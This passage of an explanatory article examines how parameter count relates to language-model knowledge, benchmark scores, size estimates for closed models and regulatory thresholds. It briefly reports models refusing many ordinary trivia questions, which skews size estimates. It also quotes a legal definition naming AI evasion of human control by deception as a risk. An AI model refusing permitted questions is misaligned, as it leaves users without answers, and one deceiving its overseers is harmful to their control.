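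More computation doesn't seem to add capacity. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token, which adds computation but no parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes tests of such models on synthetic biographies. According to the summary in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), looping did not raise capacity above about 2 bits per parameter.

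*Closing the Loop* (2026) reports the same contrast on ordinary benchmarks. It compared a looped model with a dense model that had 2.7 times as many parameters and used the same compute per answer. The looped model scored within about a point of the dense model on mathematics and reading comprehension, but the dense model scored higher on knowledge and common sense. Both were trained on the same text, so this is cleaner evidence than VibeThinker-3B's weakness on knowledge tests that reasoning needs fewer parameters than facts do. The looped model took more compute to train.

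### What 3 billion parameters could hold

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters can store 6 billion bits. If it stored nothing but founding years of 9 bits each, it could hold about 670 million of them. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 1.2 billion.

Real models hold far fewer facts, partly because text rarely repeats a fact often enough. If each statement of a founding year took 20 tokens, showing a model 670 million of them 1,000 times each would take 13 trillion tokens. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, which has about 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens. The model also had to learn grammar, programming and mathematics from that text. The limit falls to about 330 million founding years with 100 exposures, and to about 17 million with as much junk as in the biography experiment.

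The model also has to recognise the name each year belongs to, which takes more bits. But many real facts are easier to guess than a random year, so they take fewer than 9 bits. A count of facts is therefore much less certain than a count of bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. This assumes that these 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which they believe but do not show. Lu and colleagues (2024, cited in Bojie Li's 2026 *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*) estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, an open database, after 100 passes over the data. The two estimates cover different collections of facts, but the gap of more than a hundredfold shows that the bits-per-parameter figure alone is a poor guide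 to how large a model needs to be.

### Rare facts and model size

Ordinary text mentions a few facts very often and most facts rarely. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how much this affects what models recall. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

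People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many such documents, which is good evidence that the documents were responsible for the correct answers.

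For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count (R² = 0.98). If extended, the line would reach human accuracy at more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model. The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵. Neither number is a useful forecast, because both come from extending a line for one model family far beyond the model sizes it was fitted to.

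Models at that time were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion, so the same rare fact probably appears more often in the training data of current models. Size still matters for recall. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Pro led the smaller V4-Flash by 25 points on factual recall, but by only 2 to 7 points on four benchmarks of mathematics, programming and exam questions.

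### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

Li at Pine AI (not the Li of the biography experiments) used this relationship in reverse. If larger models know more rare facts, a model's score on a test of rare facts should roughly indicate its size, even when its maker keeps the size secret.

Of the test's 1,400 questions, 557 come from Wikidata and ask, for example, when a museum opened. Another 345 ask for a computer scientist's research area and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. A language model wrote most of the others. Li tried to exclude questions that a model could answer by reasoning.

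The questions fall into seven tiers of 200, based on which of six reference models answer them correctly. The reference models range from Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. Tier 7 contains the questions that none of the six answered correctly. A model's score is its share of correct answers in each tier, averaged over the tiers.

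Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 0.159 × log₁₀ N + constant

Each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to the score, and each doubling adds almost 5. The line explains 91% of the variation in scores. Li tested the line's predictions by leaving out each model in turn and estimating its size from the other 92. Half of the estimates were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, and 86% were within a factor of 3.

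The score can grow with the logarithm of N even if the number of stored facts grows in proportion to N, because rare facts vastly outnumber common ones. Suppose models learn facts in order of popularity, and a test has equal numbers of questions on facts ranked 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on up to a billion. A model that knows the million most popular facts gets 67% of the questions right. One with ten times the capacity knows 10 million facts and gets 78%.

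The score therefore doesn't measure capacity directly. At 9 bits each, 1,400 facts come to fewer than 13,000 bits, which a network with several thousand parameters could in principle store if it learned nothing else. The test can indicate size only if its questions are a fair sample of what a model has learned. Li has published the questions, so a developer could inflate a model's score by training on them.

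For the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters only 41%. This agrees with the biography experiment. The true difference is probably smaller, because most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range makes their relationship to scores harder to see.

Li compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, adjusting for size. Scores rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so there was no clear improvement. The Densing Law, a claim that models of a given size improve rapidly, would predict 1.29 points a month.

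There may still have been some improvement. The upper end of the interval would be a useful gain, equivalent by the slope in this comparison to making a model about 1.8 times larger each year. A flat trend also doesn't show that models have reached their capacity. Newer models have usually trained on more text, which should help them remember facts, but developers have also moved the training mixture towards mathematics and code, and some newer models refuse more questions. These changes may have offset each other. Developers haven't clearly improved factual recall at a given size, but this result leaves open whether they could if they tried.

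In 30 pairs of otherwise similar models, the version that reasoned before answering scored only 2.3 points higher on average. The benefit was mostly in the middle tiers, with none in tier 7, which is what we would expect if reasoning helps a model find stored facts but can't supply missing ones.

### Why the sizes of closed models remain uncertain

The first version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* attracted attention because it estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan reran the code and found two problems that considerably affected the estimate.

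One was the scoring. The first version subtracted a point for each wrong answer but nothing for a refusal, so a model that got 20% of a tier right and 60% wrong should have scored −40%. But the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. This mostly helped small models, which guess more often when they don't know an answer. It made the fitted line too flat, so a lead in score translated into too large a difference in estimated size. A 10-point lead meant 4.8 times as many parameters with the floor at zero and 2.3 times without it.

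The other problem was that some questions were ambiguous or wrong. Sturgeon and Chan flagged 131 of the 1,400, most of them about researchers who share a name with another researcher. Others had no single correct answer, such as the year Oxford was founded, which is not agreed because teaching there began long before the university received a charter.

Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. Sturgeon and Chan don't claim that 1.5 trillion is right. Removing the floor also made the line fit the open-weight models less well, with R² falling from 0.917 to 0.815, so their correction isn't clearly the better way to estimate size. But they showed that two reasonable corrections, one to the scoring and one to the questions, can together change the estimate by a factor of more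 than six.

Li accepted the criticism. He tried several combinations of penalties, floors and reference models, and the resulting estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He called the work an early-stage study that cannot yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models, and said he should have reported a range instead of a single number.

In response, the current version no longer penalises wrong answers, so the floor makes no difference. Li also removed 89 ambiguous questions, leaving 1,311, and now gives ranges for the estimates. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Even this range is probably too narrow, because it leaves out uncertainty about how to score the answers. Hardly any open-weight models have more than a trillion parameters, so the line is also difficult to check at that end.

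Refusals can also make a model look smaller than it is. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored only 51.1%. The newer model declined to answer 85% of the tier 5 questions, compared with 15% for the older one. The fitted line would make Sonnet 4 less than one-twentieth the size of its predecessor. Li thinks refusal policy explains most of the difference and treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

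The findings about open-weight models have held up better than the estimates for closed ones. Larger models still know more rare facts after the corrections, though the relationship is looser. Sturgeon and Chan found no clear improvement over time in any check they ran, including comparisons within the same vendor and with or without the floor. The advantage of total over active parameters also remains in the current version, though the reservation about the narrow range of active counts still applies.

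### Search in place of memory

A model that can look facts up needs to store fewer of them. It can do this through retrieval, in which a system searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. Keeping text on disk costs far less than storing facts in parameters, and correcting or updating a document doesn't require retraining the model.

Kandpal and colleagues tested this in 2022 on models with up to 20 billion parameters. When they gave the models the Wikipedia passage that contains the answer, accuracy rose dramatically, most of all for rare facts. The models then did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people do. In a more realistic test, a simple search program ranked paragraphs by the words they shared with the question. Given the three top-ranked paragraphs, a model did better than from memory at every level of rarity, and again improved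 most on rare facts.

When a question asks directly for a fact, search can make up for much of what a small model hasn't stored. *RPDR* (2026) recommends it for rare facts partly because language models tend to confuse them with better-known ones. *T1* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds for using tools in arithmetic. In its setting, a model that checks sums of numbers below M must memorise on the order of M³ information, while a model with a tool that checks them needs to memorise none. Unlike that tool, which always gives the right answer, a search may return nothing useful. In the 2022 tests, the search program found the right paragraph somewhat less often for rare facts.

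Mistakes also add up when a task needs several facts. If each search finds the right passage 90% of the time, five separate searches will all succeed only 59% of the time. The model must then read the passages correctly and detect whether any sources disagree or are out of date.

A small model that looks up an answer can need more computation than a large model that already knows it. Three retrieved paragraphs of 300 words each come to about 1,260 tokens, which a model with 3 billion parameters needs roughly 7.6 × 10¹² FLOP to read. A model with 70 billion parameters that knows the answer and processes only 30 tokens needs about 4.2 × 10¹² FLOP. The small model still takes far less memory, but the device it runs on also needs a connection or a local copy of the documents.

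The hardest knowledge to replace with search is what a model needs in order to know what to search for. A doctor reading a list of symptoms may think of a rare disease because she has heard of it, and can then look up the details. A model that has never learned of the disease may search for each symptom separately and find only common illnesses. Similarly, a programmer who doesn't know that a suitable algorithm exists may not think to look for it. A small model with good search can probably do without most dates and birthplaces, but it still has to store enough about a subject to recognise what it needs to look up.

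## What comparisons of released models show

People choosing a language model must choose among released ones, which differ in much more than size. Observational studies look for a relationship between these models' scores and their parameter counts. The studies cover more models than any one laboratory could afford to train, from a wider range of makers, but they don't hold the other differences between models constant.

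### Why size is hard to isolate

Released models differ in release date as well as size. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on questions about what other people believe, want and feel. Llama-2-13B beat Llama-2-7B, and Qwen2.5-72B beat Qwen2.5-7B, as their sizes would suggest. But Qwen2.5-7B, from 2024, beat Llama-2-13B and Mixtral-8x7B, two larger models from 2023.

Because training recipes improve, age can distort the apparent effect of size in either direction. Suppose that at any one date a model with ten times the parameters scores 5 points more, and that models of any one size gain 10 points a year. A line fitted to score and size alone then has a slope of

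5 + 10 × k

points per tenfold increase in size, where k is how many years newer the larger models are, on average, for each tenfold increase. If k is 0.5, size seems to be worth 10 points, twice its true effect. If the larger models are half a year older instead, size seems to be worth nothing.

Budgets cause a similar problem. A company that can afford to train a very large model can usually also afford more text, more experiments and longer post-training. Companies also tend to release the models that turned out well. And comparisons can include most of the leading commercial models only if someone guesses their size.

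### Regressions across makers

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how much these other differences matter. It catalogued 92 open base models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, and recorded each model's size, training tokens, architecture and mix of training text. Many developers don't publish the mix. To estimate it for their models, Liu and colleagues had each model generate thousands of passages from an empty prompt and then classified the passages, since a model tends to produce the kinds of text it was trained on.

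They then predicted benchmark scores with decision trees, which sort models into groups by thresholds such as "more than 7 billion parameters". They trained the trees on two thirds of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. The table gives the average error in percentage points. In LAMBADA, a model must predict the last word of a passage, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

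| Benchmark | Always guessing the median score | Size and training tokens | With design features added | Reduction from design features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 28% |
| HellaSwag | 12.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 19% |
| GSM8K | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 16% |
| HumanEval | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 14% |
| MMLU (5 examples) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 11% |

Design features reduced the error by 3% to 28% across all the benchmarks. The paper emphasises this improvement, but the middle columns also show how much size and tokens predict on their own. On MMLU, they remove about two thirds of the error from always guessing the median, and everything else Liu and colleagues recorded removes only a little more. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, size and tokens remove less than a third of that error.

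The gain from design features is probably somewhat overstated, because Liu and colleagues added the features one at a time and kept those that most reduced the error on the same collection of models. But a tree that splits on size and tokens can also separate one maker's models from the rest, which biases the comparison in the opposite direction. A model in this collection with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens is almost certainly a Llama 3, so part of the apparent effect of scale in the table may come from Meta's recipe.

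The most influential design feature was the share of code in the training text. Models trained on more code scored better on programming, but above roughly 20 to 25% code, they scored worse on everyday language tasks. Liu and colleagues checked this by training 460-million-parameter models on different mixtures, and the results mostly agreed. Architecture mattered less, with three popular design choices each associated with gains of only about 1.5 to 3.4 points after a correction for the tendency of noisy results to look large.

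Studies of single skills find a weaker link with size. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on a short story in which John puts a book in a box and someone moves it to a basket, either in front of him or while he is away. The test compares the probabilities a model gives to "box" and "basket" as the place where John thinks the book is. The models averaged 56.4% accuracy, compared with about 83% for people and 50% for guessing.

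A regression on size, training tokens and instruction tuning explained 44% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.44). Only size had a statistically significant effect, with accuracy rising about 8 points for each tenfold increase. The best score, 74.5%, came from versions of OLMo 2 13B, not the larger OLMo 2 32B. The regression probably understates its margin of error, because it treats the 41 models as independent even though they belong to only five families and include base and fine-tuned versions of the same network.

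In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 236 expert-written open questions about language and literature, and experts marked the answers. Parameter count correlated with the average mark (r = 0.56), but this result depended on guessed sizes for three commercial models, which had the three highest marks. Among the 14 models of known size, no correlation was statistically significant.

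This is weak evidence that size doesn't matter. With 14 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to pass the usual 5% threshold, so the test would miss a moderate effect. The 14 also included two base models, which scored under 3% because their answers rarely contained the analysis the questions asked for. One of them, DeepSeek's V3 Base, has 671 billion parameters, and the same network scored 40.5% after post-training. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 51.1%, more than any other open-weight model in the study, but it is much newer than DeepSeek V3.

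### The best attainable score for a given amount of compute

Most models on a public leaderboard are modified copies of a few base models, and their scores vary widely, so their average is a poor guide to what a base model can do after good post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates, for each benchmark, the score that 98% of models stay below, given the compute used to pre-train their base model. It combines about 5,000 existing results with its own tests of about 2,400 models released up to March 2026.

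Zhang and colleagues didn't use the highest score, because a single odd model can determine it. One modified copy of Llama-3.2-1B, named "Benchmaxx", scored 48% on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, while the next best copy scored 8%. An improvement in method would probably have spread to other copies, so a lone result may come from test questions in the training data. They did not try to establish the cause. The highest score also tends to rise simply because people submit more models.

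To find the 98% curve, they penalised errors unequally. A model that scores one point above the curve costs 0.98, and one that scores a point below it costs 0.02. Raising the curve slightly saves 0.98 for every model above it and adds 0.02 for every model below, so the total cost is lowest when 2% of the models lie above. The curve itself has an S shape:

q = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

q is the attainable score and z is the base-10 logarithm of the pre-training compute. The other letters are constants fitted to the data, with b at least 0 so that more compute never lowers q. The table gives the attainable scores at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 21 trillion tokens.

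| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit | 83% |
| BBH | varied reasoning tasks | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | exam questions | 56% |
| MATH level 5 | the hardest competition problems in MATH | 54% |
| MuSR | reasoning about stories in several steps | 54% |
| GPQA | hard science questions | 42% |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such curves last by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. On BBH, MMLU-Pro, MuSR and GPQA, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many new models scored above the curve.

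"Stable" is a generous word for this, because if the share below the curve can be anywhere from 96% to 100%, the share above it can be double what was predicted. The three test periods also cover only July 2024 to March 2025. Over all six benchmarks, the S-shaped curves were off by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute, so including compute improved the forecasts, but not dramatically. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested themselves are better evidence, because they extend to March 2026. The old curves still formed an upper limit for nearly all of these models, with MATH level 5 again the main exception.

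The curves also show where post-training helps most. Base models already score close to the attainable level for their compute on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on MATH level 5 and IFEval. This is consistent with the experiments in which post-training improved mathematics much more than factual knowledge.

### What 13 billion parameters can reach

Compute combines parameters and training tokens, so these curves can't isolate size. Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted a second model, with parameter count and release date:

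ln(q / (1 − q)) = α + βx + φ(t) + δg + θxg

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer at the 98% level. On the right, x is the logarithm of the parameter count, φ(t) is a smooth trend over time, and g is 0 for early models and 1 for late ones. The effect of size is β for early models and β + θ for late ones.

| | MATH level 5 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable at 13 billion parameters, earliest models | 3% | 15% |
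| Attainable at 13 billion parameters, latest models | 94% | 52% |
| Size effect, earliest models | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Size effect, latest models | 0.76 | 0.47 |

As the second row shows, a fairly small model can now solve nearly all of these mathematics problems but correctly answer only about half of the exam questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that scale still limits knowledge, and that post-training doesn't remove the advantage of larger models.

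But the size effects in the same table suggest that size still matters for mathematics. They grew over time on both tests, and the later effect is larger for mathematics. If x is a natural logarithm, a tenfold increase in size multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(2.3 × 0.76), or 5.8, on MATH level 5 and by 2.9 on MMLU-Pro. Going from 13 billion to 130 billion parameters would then raise the attainable score from 94% to about 99% on MATH level 5 and from 52% to about 76% on MMLU-Pro. Mathematics gains far fewer points because its score is already close to 100%, but its share of wrong answers falls by a factor of more than five, compared with a factor of about two on MMLU-Pro.

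The size effect may have grown partly because early scores were close to chance. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing gives about 10%, and even the best early models with 13 billion parameters reached only 15%. With scores that low, larger models had little opportunity to show an advantage. The table also gives no margins of error, and only a few models lie near the upper edge in any period.

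In the 2026 data, newer models raised the attainable score on MATH level 5 mainly at high levels of compute, with little sign of improvement at low levels. This is consistent with the 94%, because training a small model can take a lot of compute. Training 13 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens, the number Alibaba used for Qwen3-0.6B, takes 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly five times as much as Gopher. So the small models that do well at mathematics may have few parameters but still use a lot of training compute. VibeThinker-3B suggests that an unusually thorough training recipe can get more from a small base model, but such models are too rare to move a curve that 2% of models exceed.

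The moving boundary also explains why the two estimates for mathematics look inconsistent. The 54% estimate at 10²⁴ FLOP is based on models from all periods, while the 94% estimate is based only on models from the latest period. For MMLU-Pro, where the boundary moved less, the two methods give 56% and 52%.

### Contamination and training on the test task

A rising boundary on a public benchmark can mean that models have become more capable, that their training data included the benchmark's questions (contamination), or that they were trained on questions of the same type (training on the test task). A developer who adds thousands of multiple-choice exam questions to the training text will raise the model's MMLU score without copying any MMLU questions. This isn't dishonest, and the model may really have learned something, but comparing it with an older model that had no such training is misleading.

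The simplest test for contamination is to use questions written after the model's training, as VibeThinker's developers did with recent programming contests. When only scores are available, one can compare two benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues used the 2025 AIME contest and an older set of 500 MATH problems. Every model in the comparison came out after the MATH problems, but some came out before the AIME problems became public in February 2025. They fitted

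ln(y / (1 − y)) = α + β ln(m / (1 − m)) + γ × (1 if released after AIME 2025, otherwise 0)

where y is a model's AIME score and m its MATH score. If leaked AIME questions had helped the later models, γ would be positive. With a γ of 0.4, for example, a later model would score 60% where its MATH result predicted 50%.

For 90 models with overlapping MATH scores, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence of contamination but couldn't rule out a modest amount. γ would be too low if newer models had also seen more of the MATH problems, because both scores would be inflated. It would be positive even without contamination if newer training methods helped more on AIME than on MATH.

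To test for training on the test task, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2024 that researchers fine-tune every model on the same practice material before comparing them, which requires access to the models. Models already trained on similar material gain little from this, so the others catch up. The remaining differences are more likely to reflect what the models learned in general. They argued that unequal training on the test task can explain why one family of models seems better than another and why some abilities seem to emerge suddenly with scale.

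Both problems affect comparisons of size. If developers train small models more heavily for popular tests, those models will look closer to large ones than they are. If large models are newer and have had more of this training, they will look further ahead than they are. Correcting for release date alone can't separate the effect of being newer from the effect of training for tests, because that training has increased over time.

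### The Densing Law

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) makes the boldest claim about small models catching up. It defines a model's capability density as its effective parameter count divided by its actual one. The effective count is the number of parameters that a model built with a fixed reference recipe would need to get the same score. A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model would has a density of 3.

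Calculating the effective count takes two fitted curves. Xiao and colleagues first trained small reference models and fitted their loss on benchmark answers:

L = aN^−α + bD^−β

They then used well-trained open models to fit an S-shaped curve from this loss to the benchmark score. To rate a new model, they run the steps backwards. Its score gives a loss L̂, and the first formula gives the number of parameters that would produce that loss with D₀ = 1 trillion training tokens:

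effective N = ((L̂ − bD₀^−β) / a)^(−1/α)

Xiao and colleagues applied this to 29 open base models, using five benchmarks of exam questions, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density rose exponentially with release date, as ln(density) = 0.007 × days + constant. Since ln 2 / 0.007 is 99, the highest density doubled about every 99 days, or 3.3 months. In a later version of the work, the doubling time is about 3.5 months. They cite the example of MiniCPM-1-2.4B, which was released four months after Mistral-7B and matched it with about a third of the parameters.

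The calculation extrapolates far beyond the reference models. The largest had 0.83 billion parameters, and none was trained on more than 60 tokens per parameter, or about 50 billion tokens. Good models have effective counts far above 0.83 billion, and the formula assumes 20 times as many tokens as any reference model was trained on. The exponent −1/α also magnifies errors. If α is 0.35, as in the corrected Chinchilla formula, estimating the size term 5% too low makes the effective count 16% too high.

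A more basic objection is that density counts extra training as if it were a better use of parameters. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has a combined penalty of about 0.205. A model trained on only 1 trillion tokens would need about 23 billion parameters to do as well. The small model therefore has a density of 2.9, which corresponds to five months of progress under the law, but that gain comes entirely from training on 15 times as many tokens, without any improvement in data or design.

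Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate depends on the benchmarks and reference models. All five benchmarks were already public and popular, so contamination or training on similar questions could raise newer models' scores and hence their density. Progress also varies by subject. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, open models of a given size barely improved at recalling rare facts over almost three years. The good fit (R² of about 0.93) is weaker evidence than it looks, because the trend follows the highest density reached so far, which cannot fall.

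Taken literally, the law already gives an implausible result. If the parameters needed to match Mistral-7B, released in September 2023, halved every 3.3 months, they would fall by a factor of about 1,900 in three years, to fewer than 4 million. At 2 bits per parameter, such a model could store fewer than 8 million bits of facts, very little for a test like MMLU. The law describes well how quickly small models improved on popular tests in 2023 and 2024, but someone planning for a particular task shouldn't assume that it will need only half as many parameters in a few months.

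In the paper, models that developers had made by pruning (removing parameters) or distilling a larger model usually had a lower density than the original, which means that they used their parameters less effectively.

### Shrinking and growing at the frontier

For a time, even the leading commercial models seemed to be getting smaller. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. All three figures are estimates, because the developers have not disclosed the models' sizes.

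The method relies on larger models being slower to run, more expensive or both, because each token takes more arithmetic and more reading from memory. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo reached at most about 55 tokens a second and cost $30 per million, and the original GPT-4 cost $60.

Estimating a model's size from its price requires knowing the cost of the hardware. Erdil assumed $3 an hour for an Nvidia H200, a processor for AI data centres, so eight of them would cost $24 an hour. If they produced 2,000 tokens a second for all users combined, they would produce 7.2 million tokens an hour at $3.33 per million, and a price of $10 per million would leave a comfortable margin. If a larger model produced only 500 tokens a second on the same hardware, each million would cost $13.33, and the provider would lose money charging $10.

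Erdil compared GPT-4o's speed and price with a model of inference costs and estimated that GPT-4o is about an eighth of GPT-4's size, but said the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. The provider's profit margin is unknown, and better software can make a model cheaper to run without making it smaller. Estimates based on how accurately a model answers questions about rare facts avoid these problems but have others, and their margins of error are at least as wide.

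Erdil gave several reasons why models had shrunk. Demand for AI services had grown quickly, which made models that are cheap to run more attractive. Developers had also switched from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's, distilled large models into smaller ones, and begun to have models generate long reasoning, which makes speed more important. He thought the switch to Chinchilla's advice would reduce sizes only once and expected them to grow again, with an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4.

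Nobody outside the companies can check that forecast for closed models, but the best open-weight models have grown in total parameters. In December 2024 the top two, by the index Erdil used, were Mistral Large 2 with 123 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, both dense. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 2026, has 1.6 trillion, more than ten times as many as either. Only 49 billion are active for each token, which is fewer than in either of the older models.

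### How far smaller and open models trail

The two open models of December 2024 scored better overall than the original GPT-4 from March 2023. If Erdil's figure for GPT-4's size is roughly right, a model with about a twenty-fifth of its parameters overtook it within 21 months. Later tests also show smaller models catching up with larger ones, though how much they catch up varies by test.

The open-weight Qwen3-235B scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on Tong and colleagues' multiple-choice questions. The strongest closed models of late 2025 scored above 80%. Average scores on many of the older question types were above 90%, which leaves little room for models to differ. The ranking was clearer on Foster and colleagues' open questions, which models answer in their own words. Claude Fable 5 scored 72.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 64.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 59.9%, ahead of Gemma 4 31B at 51.1%.

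Gemma's result is impressive for a model of its size. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, it takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end consumer graphics card with some room for the text it is working on. It trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by 9 points and Claude Fable 5 by 21. The assessors could see the models' names while marking, which may have affected the scores, but the rankings hardly changed when GPT-5.6 Sol marked answers to reworded questions.

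Smaller models have more trouble matching larger ones on long tasks. V4-Flash, for example, fell behind V4-Pro on the harder agent tasks. The chance of making a mistake grows with each step, so a model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes 37% of 200-step tasks without a mistake, while one that is right 99% of the time finishes only 13%.

Extra reasoning may not close this gap. Erdil suggested that a smaller model could lose track of long texts or miss complicated patterns, and so gain less from each additional token of reasoning. The smaller model would still do better on a tight budget, because it could generate more tokens, but the larger one would do better on a generous budget.

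### Is size losing its predictive power?

Sara Hooker argued in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relationship between scale and capability is becoming less predictable, and that bigger models are no longer reliably better. Part of her evidence came from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, where small models increasingly beat much larger ones.

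Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on both versions of the leaderboard. They counted a model with more than 13 billion parameters as "dominated" if a smaller model had already scored higher. On the second version, dominated models were much more common for MATH level 5 than for MMLU-Pro or GPQA. On the first version, scores on many tests had bunched near the top, and in the later period extra compute brought clear gains only on MMLU. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the other tests were too old or badly contaminated.

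The count also favours small models, because it compares every large model with the best small one. In the leaderboard's first period in their data, there were 167 models based on Llama 3 8B and only 26 based on Llama 3 70B. Suppose size made no difference and people submitted 1,000 small models. Each large model would then have a 1 in 1,001 chance of beating all of them, so almost every large model would count as dominated. A high count therefore shows that many large models are poor choices, but it doesn't show what the best large models can do.

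Hooker's claim holds up well for two models picked at random, because differences in maker, age and post-training may easily matter more than a twofold or even tenfold difference in size. Zhang and colleagues also found that three underlying factors account for about 95% of the variation across the six benchmarks, and only one of them rises clearly with compute.

Size and compute still matter among the best models. The fitted effect of size on the attainable score grew, and the newest gains in mathematics came mostly from models with a lot of pre-training compute. Among leading commercial models with known or estimated compute, Zhang and colleagues saw no gain from more compute on MATH level 5 or a mock AIME, but a clear gain on GPQA Diamond. If a comparison uses mostly tests that small models have nearly solved, size will appear to have stopped mattering, even if larger models do better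 on harder tests.

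## Parameter counts as a target for regulation

Governments that want to scrutinise only the most capable AI models need a rule to identify them, preferably before release. A minimum parameter count seems a simple one, and American and European texts have both included one, though neither relies on it alone. The rules that apply in late 2026 are mostly based on training compute, sometimes along with the developer's revenue.

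### Where legal texts mention parameters

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 included parameter count in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". According to the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), such a model had to contain "at least tens of billions of parameters", be trained on broad data, generally without human labels, and work across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, or evading human control by deception. A model could meet the definition even if its maker had added safeguards.

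Because a model had to meet all these conditions, the definition excluded a 3-billion-parameter model that could help a novice make a weapon, as well as a 500-billion-parameter model that could do nothing dangerous. The phrase "tens of billions" is also vague, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether it covers a model with 15 billion parameters.

The order's reporting threshold was based on training compute rather than parameter count. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the models' parameters, and how the models performed in safety tests. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other technical conditions, these duties applied to any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or more than 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. A biological model with 5 billion parameters, well short of "tens of billions", could reach 10²³ operations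 if trained on 3.3 trillion tokens.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). His Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), created a category of "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency determines which models belong to it, and developers can submit models through a voluntary framework.

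Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of all "general-purpose" models have duties such as keeping technical documentation and respecting copyright. Recital 98 treats a model as general enough if it has "at least a billion of parameters" and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 98 Model determination based on parameters*). Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties themselves.

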